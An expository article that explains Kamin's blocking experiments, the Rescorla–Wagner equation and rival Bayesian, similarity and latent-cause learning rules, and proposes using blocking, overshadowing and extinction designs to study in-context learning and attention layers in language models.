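# Conditioning Experiments as Tests of In-Context Learning and of How Models React to Feedback

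## Conditioning experiments and learning inside a prompt

Conditioning is learning that one event signals another. In Ivan Pavlov's famous example, a metronome ticks, food arrives, and after some repetitions the dog salivates at the ticking alone. Psychologists have based many experiments on this arrangement, partly because, as Pearce and Bouton (2001) point out in *Theories of Associative Learning in Animals*, the experimenter controls when each learning episode occurs. When food depends on the animal pressing a lever, the animal controls this instead. The experiments include blocking, overshadowing and extinction, which distinguish between ways of learning that look the same when a single cue precedes a single outcome. Researchers have begun to apply them to language models, which can learn a pattern from the text in their prompt.

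A conditioning trial presents a cue that initially means nothing to the animal, such as a tone or a light, followed by an outcome that matters to it, such as food or a mild shock. The animal literature calls the cue the conditioned stimulus and the outcome the unconditioned stimulus. Associative strength is how strongly the learner expects the outcome when it meets a given cue. Experimenters can't observe it directly, so they infer it from behaviour, such as how much an animal salivates or how much fear interrupts what a rat was doing.

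### Three designs and their controls

Call two cues A and B. An arrow means that the event on the right follows the cue on the left.

| Design | First phase | Second phase | Test | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | A → outcome | A and B together → outcome | B alone | Same second phase, no earlier training on A |
| Overshadowing | A and B together → outcome | none | B alone | B alone → outcome, then test on B |
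| Extinction | A → outcome | A → nothing | A alone | Same first phase, then an equal wait without A |

Interpreting these experiments requires control groups. After blocking training, animals might respond weakly to B just because it is a faint tone that no animal learns much about. A second group rules this out if it receives exactly as many pairings of B and the outcome and responds strongly. A stricter version also gives the control group a first phase of the same length with an unrelated cue, so that both groups have met the outcome equally often. In extinction, a response can fade because the animal forgets over time, and only a comparison with animals that waited without seeing the cue can rule that out.

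### Kamin's rats

Until the late 1960s, most psychologists thought that pairing two stimuli was enough to produce conditioning. Robert Rescorla, who helped change that view, later collected textbook definitions of conditioning in *Pavlovian Conditioning* (1988), including one from 1966: "The essential operation in conditioning is a pairing of two stimuli."

*Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, Kamin's paper for a May 1967 symposium at Princeton, reported experiments that contradicted that idea. Hungry rats first learned to press a bar for food at a steady rate. Then, four times a day, a three-minute noise or light came on while they were pressing, followed by a half-second shock. A rat that expects a shock stops pressing. Kamin measured this with a suppression ratio, which is the number of presses during the cue divided by the total number during the cue and the three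 minutes before it. The ratio is 0.50 if the cue has no effect and 0 if the rat stops pressing altogether.

Every group took the same test, in which the light was presented alone. The table gives the median ratio on the first test trial for groups of 8 to 20 rats.

| First phase | Second phase | Ratio to the light |
|---|---|---|
| none | light and noise → shock, 8 trials | 0.05 |
| noise → shock, 16 trials | light and noise → shock, 8 trials | 0.45 |
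| noise → shock, 24 trials | none | 0.44 |
| light and noise → shock, 8 trials | noise → shock, 16 trials | 0.25 |

The groups in the top two rows both had eight pairings of light and shock, so if pairing were enough, they should have feared the light equally. The rats with no earlier training on the noise almost stopped pressing. The rats that had already learned about the noise kept pressing, much like those in the third row, for which no shock had ever followed the light. (The ratios for these last two groups are slightly under 0.50 because a new light disturbs any rat a little.) The group in the bottom row had the same 24 trials as the second row in the opposite order, and the light did suppress its pressing somewhat. Kamin attributed its weaker suppression, compared with the top row, to the four days between its last light trial and the test. The blocked group in the second row had seen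 the light more recently, so it had less time to forget, yet it feared the light less. When Kamin swapped the roles of light and noise, the noise failed to condition.

The rats did notice the light, although Kamin had started out with roughly the idea that the noise kept them from noticing it. Across 153 rats, the median ratio rose from 0.02 on the last noise trial to 0.15 on the first trial with the light added, before any shock had followed the light. Kamin also ran a group for which the shock rose from 1 to 4 milliamperes when the light was added to the noise. Those rats learned to fear the light (0.14). Rats that received the stronger shock from the beginning mostly did not (0.36), so the change in the shock mattered, not its strength alone. Kamin proposed that animals learn from an outcome only when it surprises them. The noise already predicted the ordinary shock, so the light added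 no information.

Blocking was not quite complete. When Kamin later trained rats on the light alone, rats with eight earlier light-and-noise trials learned faster than rats with none, with median ratios over four trials of 0.28 and 0.38 respectively. But rats with only one earlier light-and-noise trial also had a ratio of 0.28. The rats had therefore learned whatever they did about the light the first time it appeared, when the situation was still a little surprising.

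The same apparatus produced the other two effects. Overshadowing appeared after eight trials with a light and a faint noise together, when rats feared the light (0.03) but almost ignored the noise (0.42). Extinction was under way in a group that had learned to fear a noise (0.02), whose ratio rose to 0.33 by the eighth noise without a shock.

Rescorla also concluded, from a different experiment, that pairing a tone with shocks is not enough to produce learning. Two groups of rats received the same number of shocks during a tone, but one group also received shocks between tones, at the same rate. For that group, the tone carried no information about when a shock would come, and the rats did not learn to fear it, while the other group did. Researchers have since reproduced blocking in many settings, but some careful attempts have failed, and the effect depends more on the details of the procedure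 than its fame suggests.

### The Rescorla–Wagner equation

Rescorla and Allan Wagner, colleagues at Yale, turned Kamin's notion of surprise into arithmetic. They presented their model at a conference in May 1969 and published it in 1972, and Siegel and Allan (1996), in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, judge that few models in experimental psychology have had as much influence. It consists of one equation, which applies on each trial to each cue that is present:

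ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

- ΔV is the change in that cue's associative strength on this trial.
- λ is the strength that the outcome can support. A bigger shock means a bigger λ. For an ordinary outcome we can set it to 1, and when no outcome occurs it is 0.
- ΣV is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present, or in other words the learner's total prediction.
- α depends on how noticeable the cue is and β on the outcome. Both lie between 0 and 1.

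The bracket is the prediction error, the outcome that occurred minus the outcome predicted from all the cues present. The product αβ is the learning rate, the fraction of that error that one trial corrects. Engineers call this form of update the delta rule, which they developed independently to train simple neural networks.

Suppose a cue is new, the outcome is worth 1 and the learning rate is 0.3. On the first trial the learner predicts nothing, so the error is 1 and the cue's strength rises to 0.30. On the second trial the error is 0.70, and the strength rises by 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.21 to 0.51. On the third the error is 0.49, and the strength rises by about 0.15 to 0.66. The gains shrink as the error shrinks, so the learning curve rises steeply at first and then flattens.

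Theories before 1972 also produced a flattening curve, by comparing the outcome with the strength of each cue separately. Rescorla and Wagner's innovation was to compare it with the summed strength of all the cues present, which produces blocking. After sixteen trials at the rate above, Kamin's noise would have a strength of 0.997. When the light is added, the summed prediction leaves an error of only 0.003, so the light gains almost no strength. If the error depended only on the light's own strength of zero, it would be 1, and the light would condition normally. A stronger shock raises λ, so the error reappears and the light starts to gain strength, as it did in Kamin's rats. The equation also covers the shocks between tones if the cage counts as a cue, because the cage then gains strength and competes with the tone.

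The model has known failures. In an example from Pearce and Bouton, an animal that has met a cue many times with no consequence learns slowly once an outcome starts to follow it. The original equation cannot produce this effect because α stays constant. Even so, they report that most later theories kept some form of error correction. The equation has also been applied to people. Siegel and Allan describe studies in which people read about the foods a fictitious patient ate and the allergic reactions that followed, then judged which foods were to blame. These judgements also show blocking.

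### Learning without a change in the weights

The allergy studies need only a written record of cues and outcomes, which a language model can also process. A language model is a program that receives text, the prompt, and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Its weights, the billions of numbers that determine those probabilities, come from training on a vast body of text and normally stay fixed once people start using the model.

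Yet the model's behaviour can change within a single prompt. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, made this widely known with GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. They placed examples of a task in the prompt, typically between 10 and 100, and GPT-3 continued the task without any change to its weights. They called this in-context learning and described it as the inner of two loops. The outer loop is training, which adjusts the weights over a huge variety of text, and the inner loop is whatever the finished model does with the examples in front of it. *When Context Sticks* (2026) still uses this picture. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, argue that the term should also cover instructions, explanations and role descriptions, because these are also earlier text that improves later predictions.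 In that wider sense, in-context learning is any change in a model's behaviour caused by material in its prompt while its weights stay the same.

Here is a small case:

> The tavo lit up. The gate opened.
> The mirp lit up. The gate stayed shut.
> The tavo lit up. The gate opened.
> The mirp lit up. The gate stayed shut.
> The tavo lit up. The gate

If a model gives "opened" a high probability at the end of this text and a much lower one when the first four lines are missing, it has learned in context that the tavo predicts an open gate. The tavo is the cue and the opening gate is the outcome. An experimenter infers associative strength from the probability of "opened", just as they would from a rat's bar presses. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model learns a new task from its prompt or merely recognises one from training, and recognition would be hard to rule out if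 the text used "cloud" and "rain" instead of invented words. A basic blocking experiment would add a few lines in which the tavo and a new object light up together, then test the new object. A proper one would also need further controls.

A model's predictions can change within a prompt while its weights stay fixed. If we give a model the first line of the record, then the first two, then the first three, and note its prediction each time, the predictions may trace a curve like the one from 0.30 to 0.66. The output depends on the earlier text as if the model had learned from it, but nothing is stored, and a fresh prompt without the record returns the model to where it began. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) makes this "as if" more exact. It proves that running a transformer block (the repeating unit of most language models) on a query with its context is mathematically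 equivalent to running it on the query alone with slightly altered weights, though the stored weights do not change. The proof leaves open which alteration a given set of examples produces, and conditioning experiments can probe this.

*Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2024) reports a "blocking advantage" for in-context learning, meaning that networks learned better from examples grouped by kind than from shuffled ones. Here "blocking" refers to blocked practice, which is unrelated to Kamin's blocking effect.

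### Which rule, and why it matters for feedback

Several learning rules could describe how a model's output depends on the record in its prompt. One is the delta rule. Another is a contiguity rule, which strengthens any cue that occurs with an outcome, however well the learner already predicted that outcome. *Attention as Conditioning* (Qiao, 2025) shows that one type of attention layer, the component that lets a model draw on earlier text, computes exactly the Rescorla–Wagner update. The standard type in most large models matches no named theory of animal learning, so experiments are needed to find out which rule, if any, describes those models. There may be none, because a rat meets its trials one at a time and cannot go back, whereas a language model at the last line of a prompt still has access to every earlier line and need not treat them as a series of small corrections.

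A model that learns from prediction error would respond to feedback differently from one that learns by contiguity. For example, a user might approve every answer that quotes a source, and after a while the approved answers might also happen to be short. If the model updates in proportion to prediction error, it learns almost nothing about brevity, because the quotations already predicted the approval. If it follows a contiguity rule, it links brevity to approval more strongly each time and drifts towards short answers that the user did not ask for. With a fixed learning rate, an error-driven learner also changes most when it is corrected after being confident and wrong, and does not change at all after praise it fully expected.

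These predictions are about repeated pairings, but much real feedback takes another form. A user who writes "no, the meeting is on Thursday" gives the model an instruction as well as an outcome, and the model may switch its answer completely after that one sentence. A learning rate of 0.3 would describe that switch poorly, even if the same model followed the Rescorla–Wagner curve closely on tavos and gates.

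## What rival learning rules predict for each experiment

Blocking, overshadowing and extinction can identify a learning rule only if the candidate rules predict different results, and one small example is enough to compare them. A learner sees A followed by the outcome eight times, then A and B together followed by the outcome eight times, and finally B alone. A control learner skips the first eight trials. As before, the outcome counts as 1 and its absence as 0. The blocking index is one minus the ratio of the learner's response to B to the control learner's response to B, so it is 0 if there is no blocking and 1 if B ends up with no strength. For extinction, the learner sees A eight times with the outcome and then eight times without it.

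The figures below come from the simplest version of each rule. Most of the rules have adjustable settings, some of which can change the predictions considerably.

### Contiguity and prediction error

Suppose each pairing of a cue with the outcome adds 0.1 to the cue's strength under the contiguity rule. B has eight pairings in both groups and ends at 0.8, so the blocking index is 0. There is no overshadowing either, because B gains the same amount whether or not A is present. Extinction trials contain no pairings, so A stays at 0.8 unless we add forgetting. A more refined version, like the theories before 1972, adjusts each cue's strength towards the outcome separately, ignoring the other cues. At a learning rate of 0.3, B then reaches 0.94 in both groups and the index is still 0. But A does extinguish, because this version is identical to the delta rule when only one cue is present.

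The delta rule corrects all the cues present by their shared error. With the same learning rate, A reaches 0.94 after its eight trials alone, which leaves an error of 0.058. On the first trial with B, each cue gains 0.3 × 0.058 = 0.017. The summed prediction rises by twice that, the error shrinks to 0.023, and B ends the phase at 0.029. In the control group the first error is 1, so each cue gains 0.30, then 0.12 on the next trial, and both level off at 0.50. The blocking index is 1 − 0.029/0.50 = 0.94. (It always equals A's strength at the moment B first appears, so two trials of A instead of eight would give 0.51.)

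If we reverse the phases, B reaches 0.50 during the trials that present it with A. The equation changes the values only of cues that are present, so the later trials of A alone leave B at 0.50, the same as in the control group, and the index is 0.

In overshadowing, B reaches 0.50 when trained with A and 0.94 when trained alone. In extinction, A falls from 0.94 to 0.05.

Error correction can make a cue lose strength on a rewarded trial. If we train A and B separately, each reaches 0.94, so together they predict nearly twice the ordinary outcome. When we then present them together with the ordinary outcome, the error is negative and both fall towards 0.50. A contiguity rule predicts that both will rise. Gershman (2015), in *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning*, describes an experiment by Rescorla in which the cues lost strength, an effect psychologists call overexpectation.

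### A Bayesian learner with fixed cue weights

The delta rule keeps a single number for each cue. A Bayesian learner also tracks how uncertain that number is and how the uncertainty about one cue is related to the uncertainty about another. The simplest such learner assumes that each cue has a fixed true weight, that the outcome is the sum of the weights of the cues present plus random noise, and that weights are probably close to zero until the evidence suggests otherwise.

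Its best estimate is the one that statisticians get from ridge regression, which chooses the weights w that minimise

Σ(outcome − prediction)² + penalty × Σw²

The first sum runs over trials and the second over cues. The penalty is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the initial beliefs about a weight, and we set it to 1 here. A single cue with eight rewarded trials then gets a weight of 8/9, or 0.89. In the control group, A and B each get 8/17, or 0.47. In the blocking group, A gets 80/89, or 0.90, and B gets 8/89, or 0.09. The blocking index is 1 − 0.09/0.47, or about 0.81.

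The formula does not depend on the order of the trials. If we run the trials of A and B together first and those of A alone afterwards, the sums are the same and the index is again 0.81. The fall in B's strength in this reversed design is called backward blocking, and the delta rule cannot produce it.

In the Kalman filter, a method for updating these estimates one trial at a time, B loses strength on trials where it does not appear because the estimates of the two weights are linked. After eight trials of A and B together, the learner is fairly sure that the weights add up to about 1, but the trials contain no information about how to divide that total. If A's weight is high, B's must be low. The filter represents this as a negative covariance between the two weights, here −0.47, while the variance of each is 0.53. When A then appears alone with the outcome, the prediction is 0.47 and the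 error is 0.53. The filter multiplies this error by a separate learning rate for each cue, which is the covariance of the cue's weight with the prediction divided by the total uncertainty about the outcome. The rate is 0.53/1.53 = 0.35 for A and −0.47/1.53 = −0.31 for B. A rises to 0.65 and B falls to 0.31 on this trial, and seven more such trials lower B to 0.09.

Dayan and Kakade proposed this account of backward blocking in *Explaining Away in Weight Space*. In statistics, "explaining away" means that support for one explanation makes another less necessary. The first phase suggests that A and B might share the credit, but the second suggests that A deserves it all.

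The filter also predicts slow learning about familiar cues, which the Rescorla–Wagner model does not. In our example, the learning rate for a single cue is 1/2 on the first trial, 1/3 on the second and 1/10 on the ninth, whether or not any outcome occurs. A cue that has appeared eight times with no consequence therefore starts training with a learning rate of 1/10. Surprise has no effect on the learning rate, which Gershman counts as a limitation because animals in some experiments learn faster about a cue after its outcomes have been inconsistent.

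Extinction is slow for the same reason. After eight rewarded trials and then eight unrewarded ones, the estimate is 8/17, or 0.47, close to the plain average of 0.5. The order of the trials doesn't change this estimate, whereas the delta rule gives 0.05 if the unrewarded trials come last and 0.94 if they come first.

These numbers depend on the assumption that the true weights never change. Gershman lets them drift a little, with a variance of 0.01 per trial, and keeps the noise variance and the initial variance at 1. The drift makes older trials count for less. With these settings, extinction leaves 0.35 instead of 0.47, and the blocking index is about 0.84 in the usual order and 0.75 in reverse. This drift makes order matter slightly, but backward blocking remains strong.

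The Bayesian learner also predicts that extinguishing A after the blocking experiment will strengthen B. Eight trials of A without the outcome suggest that A was not responsible for the earlier outcomes, so B's weight rises from 0.09 to 0.45, although B is absent throughout. After overshadowing, the same treatment raises B's weight from 0.47 to 0.81. The delta rule leaves B's weight unchanged in both cases. Gershman cites animal experiments that found both kinds of increase, and reproduces both increases in simulation.

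### Retrieval by similarity

A learner might instead store every past trial and compute nothing until it needs a prediction. It then averages the outcomes of trials similar to the present one, giving the closest matches the most weight. Standard attention layers also take an average of stored values weighted by similarity, so this rule is an obvious candidate for language models.

In the blocking example, every trial that contained B ended with the outcome, so the average is 1 in both groups and the index is 0, in either order. In extinction, half of the trials with A had the outcome, so the average is 0.5.

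The blocking example is a little too easy for this learner, because every trial includes the outcome. Suppose we add eight trials in which an unrelated cue, C, is followed by nothing. A stored trial has a weight of 1 if it matches the test exactly, 0.5 if it shares one of its two cues with the test, and 0.1 if it shares none. The response to B is then 0.83 in the control group and 0.86 in the blocking group, where the trials of A alone raise the average slightly. The index is about −0.03, a small effect in the opposite direction from blocking.

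The same calculation gives a response to B of 0.91 when B was trained alone and 0.83 when it was trained with A. The response is lower in the second case because B alone is a poorer match for a trial that contained two cues, so the result looks like weak overshadowing even though the cues are not competing. An overshadowing experiment that compares a pair with a single cue therefore can't distinguish competition from imperfect matching. This matters for text, where a sentence about two objects differs from a sentence about one in several ways.

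Recency weighting also makes extinction results harder to interpret. If each stored trial counts 0.7 times as much as the one after it, the weighted average after extinction is 0.05, almost exactly what the delta rule gives. A fast decline during extinction therefore does not prove that the model learns by error correction.

### Inferring that the situation has changed

The rules so far treat all trials as evidence about one unchanging or slowly changing relationship. But a rat that has had twenty shocks and then none might reasonably conclude that its situation has changed. It would then have no reason to revise what it learned about the earlier situation.

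After extinction, animals behave as if they kept the original learning. In *The computational nature of memory modification*, Gershman, Monfils and colleagues (2017) list three ways an extinguished response can return without any new pairing of cue and outcome: after a delay, after the animal receives the outcome without the cue, or when the animal goes back to the place where it was first trained. Under the delta rule, extinction is unlearning, which they say is widely considered wrong.

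The response's return in the original place is weaker evidence against the delta rule than it looks, because the place can itself count as a cue, as the cage did for Rescorla's shocks between tones. If training happens in one room, A and the room each reach 0.50. If extinction then happens in a second room, A falls to 0.25 and the second room to −0.25. Back in the first room, the prediction is 0.25 + 0.50 = 0.75, so the response returns. A return after a delay in the same place is harder to explain this way.

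Gershman and colleagues propose that an animal sorts its experience by hidden, or latent, causes, and learns a separate set of associations for each. Gershman, Blei and Niv, in *Context, Learning, and Extinction*, had earlier applied a similar idea to changes of setting. In the 2017 version, each trial involves the following steps:

1. Each known cause gets a prior weight, which is higher if the cause was active often and recently. Every past trial assigned to the cause contributes one divided by the time since that trial. A completely new cause gets a small constant weight.
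2. The learner predicts the outcome under each cause and averages the predictions, weighted by how probable the causes are.
3. Once the outcome is known, Bayes' rule shifts belief towards the causes that predicted it well.
4. The delta rule updates the associations of each cause, in proportion to the belief that this cause was active.

On the first unrewarded trial in our extinction example, with trials one unit of time apart, the old cause has a prior weight of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8 = 2.72. We give a new cause a weight of 0.1. The old cause predicts an outcome of 0.94, while a new cause has no associations and predicts 0. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, the missing outcome is about 139 times as likely under the new cause. The probability of the new cause is therefore 13.9/(13.9 + 2.72), or about 84%, ignoring how well each cause predicts the appearance of A. The delta rule then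 makes most of its correction to the new cause's associations, which need no correction because they already predict 0.

If the learner assigns all eight unrewarded trials to the new cause, the old association stays at 0.94. On the next trial, the old cause has only about a fifth of the prior weight because its trials are less recent, and the learner predicts 0.18. After a gap of a hundred time units, both sets of trials are about equally old. The old cause then has 29% of the weight and the new cause has 31%, with the rest going to a possible third cause that has no associations yet. The prediction rises to 0.27, so the response partly recovers without new training.

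How fast the response falls depends on how firmly beliefs carry over from one trial to the next. *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain* reports a simulation of a related model with ten rewarded trials and 80 unrewarded ones. The model infers a new state as soon as the outcomes stop, and the response drops sharply, then recovers briefly after a delay. In *A flexible and generalizable model of online latent-state learning*, a delay spreads belief evenly over the known states, so the prediction returns to about halfway between its levels at the end of training and the end of extinction. According to that paper, the 2017 model adjusts for delays but underestimates how strongly responses return.

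Under the theory, a large error signals a new cause, so extinction that avoids large errors should change the old association instead of leaving it intact. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* reports an experiment that later supported this prediction. Fear of a tone did not return when the experimenters made the shocks gradually rarer during extinction, but it did return after ordinary extinction and when the shocks became gradually more frequent. None of the simpler rules explains this difference. The result is also useful in practice, since fears often come back after exposure therapy. *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* discusses such relapses in terms of both latent causes and the older idea that a new memory competes with the original one.

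For blocking, the prediction depends on whether the learner treats the arrival of B as a change of situation. If it assigns every trial to one cause, it calculates almost as Rescorla and Wagner's rule does, and the index is about 0.94 in the usual order and 0 in reverse. If it infers a new cause when B appears, what it knows about A no longer applies, B gains strength as it does in the control group, and blocking disappears. A failure to find blocking would therefore not rule out learning from prediction errors.

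### Competition at the time of the test

The accounts so far attribute blocking to the learning process or to the learner's estimates of the weights. The comparator hypothesis, which the psychologist Ralph Miller proposed in the 1980s, attributes it to how the animal responds at the test. On this view an animal learns by something close to contiguity, so the blocked rats did learn that the light came before the shock. They also learned that the light came with the noise and that the noise came before the shock. When the light appears at the test, the animal remembers the noise and compares the two as predictors of the shock. It responds strongly to the light only if the light is the better predictor.

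This account predicts blocking in both orders because the comparison uses what the animal knows about A at the time of the test. It also predicts that extinguishing A will increase the response to B, because B is then compared with a weaker A. The size of each effect depends on how much weight the comparison gets, so the hypothesis doesn't predict a single number for our example.

The comparator hypothesis has a mixed record. *The fate of redundant cues* describes an experiment in which food followed two different pairs of cues. The experimenters then presented one cue from the first pair without food and one cue from the second pair with food. The hypothesis predicts that the response to the remaining cue will rise in the first pair and fall in the second, but neither response changed significantly. The paper notes that 56 trials without food may have been too few, and that cues paired with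 food may resist this kind of competition. The Bayesian learner with fixed weights predicts the same rise and fall, so the result is a problem for it as well.

### The predictions side by side

The table gives the blocking index for both orders, the strength of B after training with A and after training alone, and the strength of A after extinction. "Recovery" means the return of an extinguished response after a delay.

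| Rule | Blocking | Backward blocking | Overshadowing: B with A / B alone | Left after extinction | Does trial order matter? | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contiguity, fixed gain | 0 | 0 | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.80 | No | Nothing to recover |
| Delta rule | 0.94 | 0 | 0.50 / 0.94 | 0.05 | Yes | No |
| Bayesian, fixed weights | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.47 / 0.89 | 0.47 | No | No |
| Similarity retrieval | 0 | 0 | Equal, or slightly weaker with A | 0.50 | Only if recent trials count more | No |
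| Latent causes | 0.94, or 0 if B signals a new cause | 0 with a single cause | 0.50 / 0.94 with a single cause | Low, often after a fast drop | Yes | Yes |
| Comparator | Yes, size varies | Yes, size varies | Weaker with A | Depends on the learning rule it is combined with | Little | Not by comparison alone |

The blocking column separates contiguity and similarity retrieval from the delta rule and the Bayesian learner, but not the last two from each other. The gap between 0.94 and 0.81 doesn't distinguish them, because the learning rate is adjustable and the delta rule also gives 0.81 at a rate of 0.19. Varying the number of A trials doesn't help much either, because real measurements would rarely be precise enough to tell the two curves apart. With one, two, four and eight A trials, the delta rule at a rate of 0.3 gives 0.30, 0.51, 0.76 and 0.94, and ridge regression gives 0.35, 0.51,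 0.68 and 0.81.

Reversing the phases separates the delta rule from the Bayesian learner, because the delta rule then gives 0 at any learning rate while the Bayesian learner still gives 0.81. Blocking alone therefore doesn't show that a language model learns from prediction errors. The experiment also has to present the same examples in both orders, each with its own control. Extinction is a useful second test because its results group the rules differently. The Bayesian learner and similarity retrieval give similar values for extinction, 0.47 and 0.50, but completely different predictions for blocking.

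### Backward blocking in people and rats

The Rescorla-Wagner model, as first published, could not change the strength of an absent cue. In the 1980s, studies of causal judgement found that people do revise their view of absent cues. Participants first saw two possible causes together and later saw one of them alone produce the effect, after which they gave the other cause lower ratings.

Gershman describes an extension of the equation by Van Hamme and Wasserman in which the strengths of absent cues also change. An absent cue has a negative learning rate, so a positive error lowers its strength. With a rate of −0.15 for the absent B, B's strength in our reversed example falls from 0.50 to about 0.26, and the index is roughly 0.47 instead of 0. This works only if the learner restricts the change to cues it has some reason to expect, such as a cue previously paired with the one that is present.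 Otherwise every absent cue would lose strength on every surprising trial. The Kalman filter needs no such restriction, because two cues that have never appeared together have no covariance.

Backward blocking was harder to find in animals than in people, and several early attempts failed. It was unclear whether animals learned differently or the experiments were too different to compare. People typically judged imaginary allergy cases, while animals received food, water or shocks. Denniston, Miller and Matute (1996), in *Biological Significance as a Determinant of Cue Competition*, tested whether this difference explained the failures.

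Experimenters tested backward blocking in rats using a flashing light, an outcome that at first meant little to them. They played two sounds together before the light, and later played only one of the sounds before it. They then followed the light with a shock, so that the rats had a reason to fear whatever predicted the light. Finally, they played the other sound while the thirsty rats were drinking, and measured how long the rats took to drink for a total of five seconds. With sounds of moderate volume, rats in the backward blocking group hesitated less than the control rats. With loud sounds, which alarm rats even before training, the two groups did not differ reliably.

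In a second experiment, all the sounds were moderate, and the experimenters varied when shocks gave the outcome its meaning. Backward blocking appeared when the shocks came after the blocking phases but not when they came before. Denniston and colleagues conclude that rats and people probably process the information in similar ways, and that cues which already matter to an animal are partly protected from competition. They say they do not know why this protection exists. None of the rules in the table includes it, although it was strong enough to eliminate backward blocking.

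In *Forward and backward blocking in statistical learning*, Nazlı, Ferrari and colleagues (2024) tested whether blocking occurs when people learn a pattern without trying to, which leaves less room for deliberate reasoning. Participants saw pictures of objects in quick succession and had to classify the second as electronic or not. The first picture predicted the second, but participants were not told this. If they learned the connection, they would respond faster when the expected object appeared.

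In the backward design, with 50 participants, responses to an expected object were 10 milliseconds faster in the control condition and no faster in the blocked condition. The statistical model's 95% interval for the difference between the conditions runs from 1.3 to 17.6 milliseconds, so the effect is probably real but its size is very uncertain. In the forward design, with another 50 participants, the speedup was 19 milliseconds for the blocked picture and 8 for the control, which is the opposite of blocking. The researchers suspect that the new picture drew attention because participants already knew the old one.

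Neither rule predicts this pattern of backward blocking without forward blocking. The delta rule predicts the reverse, and the Kalman filter predicts both kinds of blocking. Nazlı and colleagues treat the backward result as evidence that people revise old associations, and they attribute the forward result to attention, which neither rule includes. The attention explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the data. The backward experiment avoids the problem of novelty but doesn't test whether novelty caused the forward result.

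## Attention layers as learning rules, tested in small models

Psychologists have to infer an animal's learning rule from its behaviour, but for some attention layers we can read the rule from the layer's equations. Qiao does this for several types of layer, then runs conditioning experiments on small trained networks to test whether the rules still show in the networks' behaviour.

For each token (a word or word fragment), an attention layer computes three vectors (lists of numbers) called the key, the value and the query. The layer compares the current token's query with earlier tokens' keys and returns a mixture of those tokens' values, weighted by how well each key matches. Qiao treats the key as the cue, the value as the outcome, and the query as the cue presented at the test.

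### Linear attention adds up pairings

Linear attention keeps one memory matrix, S, and adds to it whenever a token arrives:

S_new = S_old + kᵀv

Here k is the key, v is the value, and kᵀv is a table of every number in the key multiplied by every number in the value. To retrieve something, the layer multiplies the query by the matrix, which gives qS. (The layer first passes keys and queries through a fixed function. We can leave it out because it doesn't change the form of the update.)

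Suppose a key has two entries, one for cue A and one for cue B, and the outcome is a single number. The matrix then consists of two associative strengths, V_A and V_B. The key is (1, 0) on a trial with A alone and (1, 1) on a trial with both cues. If the outcome is 1, the update adds 1 to the strength of each cue present. The amount added does not depend on what the memory already holds, so this is the contiguity rule. On a trial without the outcome, v is 0, so the update adds nothing.

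Some layers, such as those in the RetNet design, shrink the whole matrix slightly before each addition. Old associations then fade at the same rate regardless of which cue appears. Qiao classifies this as contiguity with a fading trace.

### DeltaNet adds prediction errors

A DeltaNet layer first looks up what its memory returns for the new key and stores only the difference:

S_new = S_old + βkᵀ(v − kS_old)

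In the two-cue example, kS_old is V_A on a trial with A alone and V_A + V_B on a trial with both cues. Each cue that is present therefore changes by

ΔV = β(v − ΣV)

and a cue that is absent has a 0 in the key, so its strength stays the same. If we write λ for v and αβ for β, this is the Rescorla–Wagner equation. The match is exact for any number of cues, and when the value has many entries, each entry follows its own copy of the equation. Qiao credits Sutton and Barto with showing in 1981 that the Rescorla–Wagner model and the delta rule are the same. The new part is the translation of cue, outcome and test into key, value and query.

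Engineers adopted the delta rule because it improved performance. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes DeltaNet as linear attention with the delta rule in place of the additive update, and notes that it recalls better which items appeared together earlier in a text. *Preconditioned DeltaNet* (Tumma, Loo and Rus, 2026) discusses a related view in which such layers fit a regression from keys to values as the text arrives. Existing delta-rule layers only approximate the best fit. A layer that computed the best fit exactly would behave more like the Bayesian learner with fixed weights, and so would show backward blocking.

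### Why softmax attention has no exact counterpart

The standard attention layer keeps every earlier key and value separately. Its output is a weighted average of the values, in which the weight of trial i is

exp(q·kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ)

The numerator grows with the similarity between the query and the key of trial i, and the denominator makes the weights sum to one. (Real layers also divide q·k by a constant.)

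This layer keeps each trial's stored key and value unchanged as more trials follow, rather than correcting a running estimate. A later trial can only reduce an earlier trial's weight, because it adds a term to the denominator. Trials therefore compete when the layer retrieves them, and Qiao finds no classical learning rule with the same kind of competition. The closest rival rule is retrieval by similarity.

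With fixed vectors, softmax attention has a blocking index of 0.000, as a contiguity rule does. Its response to a cue falls roughly exponentially as the cue becomes less similar to a trained one, until the response saturates. The psychologist Roger Shepard proposed a law of this form for how people and animals generalise. Linear attention's response falls linearly instead. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025) also compare these layers as associative memories and trace softmax attention's effectiveness to its similarity function.

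### Deriving the blocking index

The blocking index has a simple formula for the delta rule. Let α now stand for the whole learning rate (the product αβ in the original equation), p for the number of trials with A alone, and n for the number of trials with A and B together. The outcome is 1.

In the first phase, each trial removes a fraction α of the remaining error, so after p trials the error is

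ε = (1 − α)^p

and A's strength is 1 − ε. B's strength is still 0, so the two cues together also predict 1 − ε. The second phase therefore begins with an error of ε.

On each trial of the second phase, both cues gain α times the current error. The total prediction rises by twice that, so the error shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2α. B's total gain is the sum of n shrinking steps:

αε + αε(1 − 2α) + αε(1 − 2α)² + … = (ε/2)[1 − (1 − 2α)^n]

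The control learner goes through the same second phase, but its error starts at 1, so B ends at (1/2)[1 − (1 − 2α)^n]. Dividing the first result by the second leaves ε, and so

blocking index = 1 − (1 − α)^p

The number of trials with both cues cancels out. With α = 0.3 and p = 8, the formula gives 0.942, which was rounded to 0.94 in the earlier example. Qiao also simulated the update at five learning rates from 0.1 to 0.5. The results matched the formula to within 0.0000001, which confirms the algebra but is not evidence about any trained model.

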